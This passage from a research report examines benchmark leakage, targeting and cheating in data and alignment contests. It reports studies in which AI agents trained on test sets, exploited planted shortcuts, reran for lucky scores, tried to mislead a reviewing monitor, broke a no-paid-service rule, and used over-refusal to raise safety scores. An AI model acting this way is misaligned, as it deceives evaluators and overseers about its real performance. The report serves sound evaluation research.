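In the filtering tracks of DataComp and DataComp-LM, entrants choose from a pool that existed before they saw the rules, so they cannot write new documents around a test question. An alignment contest could work the same way if the organiser generated a large pool of synthetic documents and checked it for test items in advance. This would prevent most deliberate leakage, but it would also exclude entrants whose main idea is a better way to write documents. Entrants could still target the test by picking the documents that most resemble it.

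### Targeting within the rules

Much of the work in these contests already targets the tests. Park, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical approach in *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge*. They assembled data to suit the contest's multiple-choice and chat tasks, took ideas from the top models on a public leaderboard, tried eight mixtures and kept one that did well across their benchmarks. Similarly, one of the filters DataComp's organisers used to build their own best dataset kept images that resembled the training images of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark among the contest's 38 tests. Adding this filter improved the ImageNet score more than the average score across all the tests.

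Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) made targeting explicit in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Their method selects web pages for pretraining in three steps:

1. A small language model converts benchmark questions and 10 million web pages into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts are similar.
2. Each question ranks the pages by similarity, and each page keeps the best rank that any question gave it.
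3. A fast classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of these pages, then scores the whole pool. By default, the researchers keep the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

Where a benchmark had training questions, they used only those, and they removed text that overlapped with the test questions. Under this report's definitions, this is targeting, with precautions against leakage.

They trained more than 500 models to measure the effect. When they targeted ten standard benchmarks, a model needed less than half as much computing power to reach a given average score as one trained on the best dataset from DataComp-LM. A model trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. Scores rose on nine of the ten benchmarks. Even the top-ranked pages were only moderately similar to the questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction), so a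 search for near-copies would find little wrong with such a dataset.

Models trained on data chosen for the ten benchmarks did best on them, but their broader capabilities suffered. In another experiment, Mizrahi and colleagues targeted 39 other benchmarks and used the original ten only for testing. The resulting models still matched or outperformed those trained on existing datasets. Choosing data to suit many varied tests therefore seems to produce more general improvement than choosing it to suit a few. If the same holds for alignment, organisers can worry less about targeting when the public evaluation covers many kinds of situation. But the 39 capability benchmarks probably have more underlying skills in common than, say, a test of honesty and a test of accepting shutdown do.

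The comparison dataset also involved some targeting. The DataComp-LM organisers had chosen the examples of good text for their filter partly by testing candidates against benchmarks. Any entrant who keeps whatever raises the public score is doing the same, perhaps without thinking of it as targeting.

The best share of the text to keep also depended on the amount of training. At 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the best models used only the top 3%, while the predicted optimum at 10²³ was about 30%. An organiser who ranks entries with small models to save money may therefore reward stricter filtering than a larger model would need.

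An entrant can also have the model practise a test's format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), using more than 50 language models. Those released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, and about 17 points higher on the mathematics test GSM8K, than older models pretrained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material (multiple-choice questions for MMLU and worked mathematics problems for GSM8K). After this, the newer models had no significant advantage. The older models had gained more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

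The same researchers changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and a set of school science questions called ARC. Older and newer models did about equally well in the usual format, where the evaluator checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did better. Equal practice removed this gap too, so the newer models' advantage had come from the format.

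This supports the earlier suggestion to add format practice to the fixed recipe. For an alignment test, the practice questions should be about neutral subjects such as geography. Practice on questions about AI behaviour would also teach every model which kind of answer scores well, which would hide differences between the submissions.

### Why Kaggle contests showed little overfitting

The largest study of past contests is more reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. During a contest, Kaggle publicly ranks entries by their scores on one part of the test data. A separate part, used only once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting",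 even though competitors had used the public scores repeatedly.

Research on automated tuning suggests something similar. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines searches for the best training settings. Such a search can replace one setting with another that scores better on the validation data but does worse on new data. This happened in about 40% of the searches, and was more common with the neural networks in the study than with most of the other methods.

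These findings suggest that the leaderboard attacks described earlier are much worse than what ordinary competitors do. An organiser who keeps the test items secret, limits submissions and draws the final items from the same source can probably expect only modest overfitting to the leaderboard. The winner's score would still be partly due to luck, because it is the highest of many.

Kaggle competitors normally upload predictions without seeing the correct answers to the test. An entrant in an alignment data contest, by contrast, can read every item in a public evaluation, usually knows which answer the organiser wants, and can score as many private attempts as their budget allows.

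People can misuse test data without meaning to cheat. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) used a program to detect leakage in data-science code and found it in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks, some of them competition entries. Their definition of leakage is wider than this report's and includes repeatedly using the same test data to choose between models. An honest entrant who drafts documents, checks them against the public evaluation and keeps the best batches would be doing the same.

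Letting competitors control the training data makes the problem worse. Kaggle hosts generally supply the training data, and competitors work mainly on the model. When the training recipe is fixed, competitors can change only the data, which can carry test content directly into the model. Competitors predicting house prices from a table the host supplies would have no equivalent to the 5,000 midnight shutdown stories.

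The Kaggle comparison also can't show whether a test measures the wrong thing, because both parts of the test data usually come from the same source. This is often fine on Kaggle, where the host wants accurate predictions on more data of the same kind. The LLM Efficiency Challenge changed the tasks between its two rounds, which may be why its results look so much worse than Kaggle's. The challenge was also a single contest, while Roelofs and colleagues studied 120.

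### A hackathon for misleading models

AI-Plans, a volunteer-run group, invited people to game alignment tests at its AI Alignment Evals Hackathon, which it held twice in 2025. The first edition ran from 25 January to 2 February, according to *join the ai alignment evals hackathon*, and the second ran from 26 April to 3 May. Participants received guides to several safety benchmarks and ten versions of one model, each trained with a different method.

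Participants joined either a red team or a blue team. According to the announcement, *Making progress bars for Alignment*, red teams were to build a model that scores high on a safety benchmark, then show that it lacks the values the benchmark was meant to measure. Blue teams were to build better benchmarks. The second edition, AI-Plans' *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* (2025), offered $50 to the red team with the most "high-score but unaligned" results. Two more $50 prizes were for the best new benchmark and the benchmark that caught the most misaligned models or red-team attempts. The event page lists 159 attendees.

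This is almost exactly the experiment an organiser would want to see, since the people who built the misleading models would also explain how they did it. However, AI-Plans does not appear to have published any winning red-team models, scores or methods from either edition. In a later comment below the announcement for *directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, the organiser said that the first edition had been disorganised and the second had gone really well. The announcement also quotes a guest judge who was impressed by the quality of the evaluations.

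The group's draft messages to universities, in a document titled *Sponsorships*, report that teams at earlier events found that safety evaluations from before January 2025 "can easily be gamed if the model is behind an API", meaning that the tester can only send it requests over the internet. The messages include no data and don't describe the method. Whoever runs the model could, for example, recognise the test questions and send back prepared answers. This wouldn't work in a data contest, where the organiser trains and runs every model.

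The hackathon did lead to at least one paper. Martin Leitgab, who took part in the April edition, said that his team's project became a paper at a workshop on multi-agent systems. That paper is almost certainly *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025), which was presented at that workshop and has Leitgab as a co-author. It compares the moral judgements of single models with those of groups of models that discuss a question, and none of its models were built to game a test.

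One of its methods would still be useful to an organiser. In the test, models rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with statements such as that some harm is acceptable for a greater good. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the meaning of each statement and the direction of the scale, so that a model with a stable view would give the same score. For most of the six models, the scores on accepting harm changed greatly, and some crossed neutral. The groups' answers also shifted. Erisken and colleagues suggest that safety training may lead models to react mainly to the first mention of harm in a question.

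An organiser could easily add reversed versions of its own questions. If a submission has mainly taught a model to respond to familiar wording, the model's apparent values may change when the wording is reversed. Ordinary models also failed this check, so the organiser would need to compare the model trained on each submission with one trained the same way on unrelated text.

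## What AI agents do when they are the contestants

Human entrants usually submit results without explaining their reasoning, so the organisers of past contests had to guess why an entry did well. An AI agent, here a language model that writes code, runs it and searches the web for hours without supervision, leaves a log of its commands and often of its written reasoning. When agents compete, researchers can use these logs to see whether an agent copied the test, and sometimes whether its reasoning identified an action as against the rules.

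Agents are also likely to enter such contests, because they are cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each of their agents, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers they recruited. At that price, one entrant could prepare hundreds of submissions, though many would probably be alike. When the agents worked on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

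The logs exist because the researchers ran the agents on their own machines. In an open contest, entrants would run their agents on their own computers, and the organiser would have to trust the logs they submitted.

### Ten hours to raise one score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, one capability test and ten hours on a single GPU. The agent had to train the model to score as high as possible on the test. It could use the internet, choose any data and training method, and run the test any number of times. The rules forbade training on the test's questions or answers, changing the scoring script, and fine-tuning any model other than the one supplied. Four base models and seven tests made 28 combinations, and the strongest agents attempted each one three times. After each run, another AI model checked the agent's code for violations.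 If it found one, the run received the base model's original score.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and their developers' post-trained versions scored 51.1%. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Much of the agents' gain may have come from format, because the base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

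The average also combines scores from separate models, each of which an agent had tuned to a single test. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, one agent raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to 89%, while Google's own post-trained version, built as a general assistant, scored 67%. As Rank and colleagues point out, this shows that agents can optimise for a narrow target, but not that they can produce a better model overall.

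The researchers found four kinds of contamination, their term for test material that gets into the training data:

- Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 did this with all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code gave the purpose as "to overfit to GPQA".
- Some wrote test items into data that they described as synthetic. Opus 4.6 labelled two such examples with their exact sample numbers in BFCL.
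- Some generated data from what they had learned about the test. Opus 4.6 examined which BFCL questions its model got wrong and wrote examples to fix those errors. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring criteria of a health test and wrote data to match.
- Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, a programming test.

In an audit of the agents added later in the study, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 cases in 84 runs, eight of them involving HumanEval. The judge flagged Kimi K2.5 on four tests and MiniMax M2.5 mainly on two. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

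Rank and colleagues stress that the best-performing agent also broke the rule most often, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and never broke the rule. The judge may also have missed some violations and flagged some runs that followed the rule.

An agent's intent isn't always clear from its logs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on BFCL test data, but the website that hosts the test labels that data "train", and the agent often failed to notice that it was test data. In another run, the same agent wrote that the rules did not allow it to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. More than four hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it used the service to generate training data. By then, the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent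 could see.

Training data written in response to observed failures is the hardest kind to police in an alignment contest. An entrant whose model keeps failing questions about shutdown in hospitals will write more documents about shutdown in hospitals, and it may be unclear whether this is legitimate targeting of a weakness or leakage from the test. PostTrainBench's instructions to its judge allowed agents to read the test questions but not to train on them, which leaves the same ambiguity. A fixed training recipe would prevent some other violations, such as Kimi K2.5 giving up on training and submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained.

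Explicit rules seem to reduce cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) repeated the HumanEval task with Claude as the agent and found no cheating in four runs under the original rules. When they deleted the four rules against specific ways of cheating, the agent cheated in four of the next five runs. One of those four runs reached 99.4% after two hours, while the best run without cheating reached 67.7% after ten. These experiments were preliminary and used different base models and time limits, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

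### Shortcuts planted in the data

The main experiment by Prasad and colleagues tested whether agents exploit flaws in the data. The agents built programs that predict a value from a table of numbers and tried to improve their score on a public test set. Each of the three tasks had a planted shortcut that worked on the public test set but not on a held-out set.

In the first task, many rows came from a single source, such as one user or device, and the same sources appeared in the training and test data. An agent could look up a source's average value instead of learning to predict the value from the other numbers. In the second task, the training data contained near-copies of the test rows with identical answers. In the third, the answers were random coin flips, so an agent could reliably score above 50% only by fitting the public answers.

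Seven agents each completed 180 runs. Two judging models classified an average of 57.1% of submissions as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no contamination flags in PostTrainBench, reward hacked in 62.2% of its runs.

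The difference may come from what the rules covered. BaitBench's rules always forbade agents from using the test answers, but the shortcuts in the first two tasks needed only the training data, and agents got no warning about them in half of the runs. A human competitor might also look up a known user's past values and consider it good modelling. Agents took these two shortcuts in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs, compared with 16.3% on the coin-flip task, where a gain required fitting the test answers. So the overall figure partly measures how often agents do what a badly designed score rewards.

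But that doesn't explain all of it, because in the other half of the runs the instructions warned against leakage and similar shortcuts, and the average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 responded most, dropping from 62.2% to 37.8%, while the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose 8 points. In a further condition, asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference. In the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned whether the shortcut was valid in about a third of these runs, but submitted the result anyway.

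An alignment contest could contain similar shortcuts by accident, such as the wording habits shared by the Article and Textbook questions. In BaitBench, the held-out set exposed the shortcuts because the researchers knew what they were and had removed them from it. An organiser can't deliberately remove a pattern they haven't noticed.

### Ten alignment failures and a hidden benchmark

Chen and colleagues had their agents optimise alignment tests instead. The researchers chose ten alignment failures and assigned five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to repair the failure in a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had four steps:

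1. The agent read a survey of earlier research and the shared leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules, and another check confirmed that the paper described the code accurately.
3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate evaluator scored the model, and the result went on the leaderboard.

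Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. The agents knew their names and the untrained model's score on each, but the evaluator kept the test items private. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. As in the LLM Efficiency Challenge, the overall score was a geometric mean, here taken across the benchmarks. It was zero if the model failed to improve on even one benchmark, so ignoring a difficult one was risky.

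A method also had to pass a capability check on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these was entirely below the untrained model's. The check could miss substantial damage, because with 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points.

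Finally, each failure had a hidden benchmark. The agents knew it existed but not what it was, and the operating system kept them from reading its data. The table shows the winning method's result on the scored benchmarks, how the hidden benchmark differed from them, and the size of the larger model on which the researchers later tried a leading method.

| Failure | Gap closed on scored benchmarks | What was new in the hidden benchmark | Size of the larger model |
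|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent using tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another kind of jailbreak | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, other occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, same benchmark | 3.7× |
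| Power seeking | 41% | Other games, same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises, repeated pushback | 2× |

The top method on the leaderboard did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, though some of these tests are more demanding than others. The power-seeking and privacy tests are near evaluations, because they come from the same benchmarks that the agents were optimising. The prompt-injection test is a far evaluation, because the model has to use tools.

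For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark and tested it on larger models. The improvements on the hidden benchmarks also appeared in these models, which is good evidence that the methods weren't exploiting peculiarities of one small model. However, because the hidden benchmark was also used to choose the method, the size of the improvement may be partly due to luck.

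They also tested the selected methods with Petri, an open-ended audit that played no part in choosing them. An auditing model receives a description of the failure, invents a new situation to provoke it, and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The selected methods lowered the ratings for almost every failure and conversation length, on both the small and the larger models. In three-turn conversations, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception.

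These deception results show that a method can score well on a leaderboard and still do poorly in an audit. The winning method closed 82% of the gap on the scored benchmarks, but its model still deceived often enough to get a poor rating in the Petri audit.

The audit also gave little support to the ranking near the top. For deception, a method in the middle of the leaderboard was rated 5.4 and the winner 5.7 (lower is better), a difference well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method was rated 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Methods near the bottom did much worse, and one of them made the deception rating worse than no training at all. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether progress stops above the middle or only slows. If a data contest behaved the same way, its leaderboard could separate good entries from bad ones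 without identifying the best.

### Why a single benchmark was not enough

An agent that has to raise scores on several tests at once can't rely on the peculiarities of one. To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others that measured the same failure. The negative figure means the model did worse than before training.

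The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. The researchers then ran each team's winner on the other measures in the jailbreak set. On average, the winners scored within 0.03 of the untrained model on a scale from 0 to 1. Typically, one measure improved and two got worse.

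In these experiments the agents never saw the test items, so copying test items can't explain the failure to generalise. The scores alone led the agents to methods that suited one benchmark's format or type of attack.

Part of the reason was surface refusal. Chen and colleagues used a separate check to reject models that refused too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, one of the three jailbreak benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones closed 28.6%. The most extreme model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

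The same thing happened when agents optimised ten safety measures at once. Twelve agents spent a week fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model, using Petri ratings as the score. The best valid submission scored 21.6, where a score of 20 could mean that the model had closed a fifth of the gap on each of the ten measures. Another submission scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten measures, but it refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in this run. In a similar run with a 72-billion-parameter model, it was a reason for rejecting every submission that outscored the winner.

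Combining many tests doesn't remove the incentive to refuse, because refusing raises scores on most of them. The experiments show that agents will find this strategy by trying to raise their score, without intending to cheat.

### What the cheating looked like

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had one model read the logs of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and a second model check every suspicious case. They confirmed cheating in 39 methods, or 2.4% of the total, and some of these involved more than one kind.

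| Kind of cheating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Running the same method again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Writing training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Trying to mislead the model that reviewed proposals | 8 |

The agents' logged reasoning makes their intention unusually clear. One agent described a repeat run as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In a contest where only scores are visible, that run would look like an ordinary resubmission. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None became the method that the researchers reported for a failure.

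The format copying is the behaviour most relevant to a data contest. The agents' instructions contained no test items, but the benchmarks were public and the agents could search the web, so they could still find out what the items looked like. An organiser who builds an alignment test from published benchmarks should expect entrants to know the format.

The studies differ too much to establish that cheating is much rarer on alignment tasks than in PostTrainBench, where the judge flagged contamination in a seventh of Opus 4.6's runs. Chen and colleagues used a later model, withheld the test items and reviewed all code before training, so their agents had less opportunity to cheat and more reason to expect detection. BaitBench's 57.1% measures something different, because it includes shortcuts from the half of its runs in which no rule prohibited them.

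The figure of 39 is also a minimum, because it includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. If the monitor missed half of the cheating, the true rate would be about 5%. The monitoring models and the agents were all versions of Claude, and might share blind spots. Some evidence doesn't depend on the monitor, however. If the winning methods had worked only because of undetected copying, they should have done badly on hidden benchmarks from other sources and in conversations generated by Petri, and mostly they did not. This is weaker evidence about the hundreds of methods lower on the leaderboards, which the researchers mostly didn't audit.

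Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Many described their plans in reasoning that the monitor could read. An agent that cared more about winning might leave the incriminating part out, and a human entrant could instruct an agent to do so or delete the log. Prize money would also give human entrants a motive that the agents in these studies didn't have. Monitoring that works on agents that state their plans may therefore give an organiser too much confidence, and AI judges that see only the submitted data have much less evidence.

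### When agents may change only the data

Most of the agents could choose the training method as well as the data, but Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments closer to a data contest. The results of the two experiments support different conclusions.

The first concerned sycophancy in a model with 2 billion parameters. The agents had to use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, but they could build the examples as they liked. Their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. The best method closed 6.0% when they could use only existing public data, unchanged, and 26.4% when they had no restrictions. Allowing one more technique, which trains a model to match its own output probabilities from another context, raised the best result from 4.5% to 18.7%.

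Data alone closed about 40% of the gap on one of the scored benchmarks but less than 2% on another. The overall score was low because it was a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results; an ordinary average would have been higher. Each condition was run only once, so the small difference between the two data-only results could be chance.

If small models in a data contest respond this weakly, luck and familiarity with the test will decide more of the ranking, even if entrants cheat no more than usual.

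The second experiment was more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best contained about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public sources. The model trained on it scored 65% on a Petri audit of ten alignment failures, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. Datasets did not qualify if they increased over-refusal or evaluation awareness, or made any of the ten failures significantly worse.

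This suggests that well-chosen data can have a large effect under a fixed training method, at least in a very capable model that has already had some alignment training. A contest that midtrains small base models on documents is a very different setting. The 65% also comes from the same audit that the agent spent 60 hours optimising against, and the sycophancy experiment measured only the scored benchmarks. Neither experiment tested the winning data on a hidden evaluation, so it is unknown how much of a gain from data alone would hold up on one.

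## What audits of released models found on capability benchmarks

People who audit a released model usually can't see its training data, and they rarely have a log that could show how an AI agent raised its score, so they have to infer leakage from the finished model. They look for three signs: the model recites test items that aren't in its prompt, its score drops on fresh or altered versions of the test, or it follows rules that appear only in the hidden grading script. Most of this work concerns capability benchmarks, where the right answer is a number, a fact or a working program.

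### Models that recite the test

Evaluators usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples followed by a test question. After answering, the model keeps writing questions and answers in the same format unless the software stops it. It normally makes these up. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let four public base models keep writing on 20 benchmarks, then checked whether the extra questions were real items from the same test.

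The researchers counted a match only if the model reproduced an item's complete question, any answer options or background text, and the reference answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. On HumanEval, the programming test, the model had to write out the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked equally well didn't count. Repeating the question being answered or the solved examples in the prompt didn't count either.

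Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval from memory. After answering one problem, it wrote the next four in their original order, including a misspelling of "example". After one question from OpenBookQA, a test of basic science and common sense, it wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched real items completely.

| Base model | HumanEval recited | OpenBookQA recited | GSM8K recited | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with recited items marked wrong |
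|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 0% | 1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 7% | 0% | 5% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 74% | 0% | 4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96% | 85% | 80% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

A match can occur without leakage. All four models produced 13% to 14% of the items in WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ in one word. A model given one sentence of a pair in its prompt can easily write the other. An alignment test generated from a template, with a hospital in one question and a bank in the next, could produce the same kind of false positive.

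### Marking the recited items wrong

The last column of the table shows Qin and colleagues' Anti-Hack score, which is a model's ordinary test score with no credit for items it recited. Those items still count toward the total. ERNIE dropped from first place to last, with its HumanEval score falling from 100% to 4% and its GSM8K score from 91% to 17%.

This adjustment is harsh because it assumes that a model would have failed every item it recited. ERNIE would probably have answered many of them correctly anyway, since on GSM8K it got about 92% of the recited questions right and about 87% of the others. If each benchmark counted only the items a model didn't recite, ERNIE would still rank first, averaging about 84, while the other three models would average between 78 and 80.

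That alternative is probably too lenient, since ERNIE may also have memorised items that it didn't recite. The clearest sign that recall helped is on GPQA, the science test, where ERNIE got about 76% of the recited questions right and 50% of the rest. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. This comparison is imperfect because the recited questions may have been easier.

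The adjusted score can also miss leakage. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 99% of the questions in HumanEval+ but only 6% together with the listed solution, so it kept nearly all of its credit under the strict rule. When the researchers required only the question to match, ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks fell further, to 60.9. No version of the rule detects paraphrases or translations, and a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question. A result of 0% therefore doesn't show that a model's training data were clean.

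An organiser could run this test on the base model before choosing it for a contest. If the base model has memorised a public alignment benchmark, every entry starts with an inflated score, and good data has less room to raise it.

### Fresh questions and reworded ones

A model can score lower on new questions than on a benchmark's published ones even if it never recites the published ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, an early large test for this gap. It contains about 1,200 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K, and the researchers checked that the two sets had similar human solve rates, numbers of steps and answer sizes. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Many of the strongest models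 showed little or no drop.

Writing new questions is expensive, so many auditors reword the old ones instead. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the rankings of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect large leaks. Two of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 10 and 17 places on GSM8K when the questions were reworded.

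Xiao and Cheng conclude that leakage among the public models was mostly uniform, raising their scores by similar amounts. The models they studied date from around 2023 and 2024, except for ERNIE, which is more recent.

In a data contest, all entries would also share any leaked items in the base model, so these would do little to the ranking, but leaked items in one entrant's submission would help only that entrant. A correlation across 47 models can also stay close to 1 when two models at the top swap places, but in a contest that swap may decide who wins the prize.

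Rewording a test can make it harder. On HellaSwag, the test about everyday situations, base models used as the clean reference scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Without a correction, they would have looked as contaminated as models deliberately trained on the test. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the clean model's drop from that of every other model.

They also found that models trained on the reworded questions showed no suspicious drop, because the models had memorised the rewordings. The leak became visible only when the researchers compared scores on reworded questions with scores on newly written ones, where the corrected gap was 33 points. An entrant trying to get past a search for copied text would probably submit rewordings too, so an organiser also needs new questions. *CleanScore* (2026) similarly warns that equal performance on reworded questions limits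 how much the exact wording could have helped, but is much weaker evidence against contamination in general.

### Familiar tasks with a detail changed

Qin and colleagues distinguish benchleaking, in which a benchmark's test examples enter the training data, from benchmaxxing, in which a developer optimises for the benchmark without training on those examples. These correspond roughly to leakage and targeting. Either could cause a model's score to drop on altered test items, but exact recitation of the original items points to leakage.

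MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in October 2026, tests whether coding agents can adapt when a familiar task changes. Lo and Lo took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, changed a requirement or the starting code, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. An altered task might, for example, require lowercase filenames. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

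These drops suggest that the agents had adapted to the original tasks. But an extra requirement can also make a task harder for an agent that has never seen the original, and similar drops in two models don't show which explanation is right. A comparison model known not to have seen either version would help, as it did in the study of reworded questions. Such a model may be hard to find for recent coding agents, though a contest organiser can train one.

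### Rules that only the grader contained

Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. Schaeffer and Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from these tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the rule.

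Qin and colleagues repeated the study on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Another AI model judged whether each stated rule had appeared in the task or in anything the agent had read while working. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. The researchers also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro then included hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in 6.

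One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges specified. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This could have been an educated guess, since choral textbooks give standard ranges. Another example is harder to explain as a guess. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, the model considered an additional correction that seemed physically justified, but rejected it because of a prohibition it attributed to its instructions. The task contains no such prohibition, and the answer the model calculated without the correction passed the hidden test.

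The comparison with Kimi K3 is useful because both models faced the same tasks and the same judge. A more capable model might guess unstated requirements more often, so the difference doesn't measure leakage alone. But guessing wouldn't easily explain why the newer model kept following a rule after the task contradicted it.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

A faulty test can make leakage easier to notice. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports from 12 open-source software projects and checks its fixes with tests the model can't see. OpenAI released this human-checked set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining unsolved tasks had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

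OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes because of details that the task never mentioned. One, for example, rejected any fix that didn't use the function name "get_annotation". Other tests checked for behaviour missing from the description, such as fixes for two other bugs. The share of flawed tasks in the full set of 500 is probably lower, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

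A model that has seen the original fix can pass tests like these without being better at programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only". The task description didn't specify it, but GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

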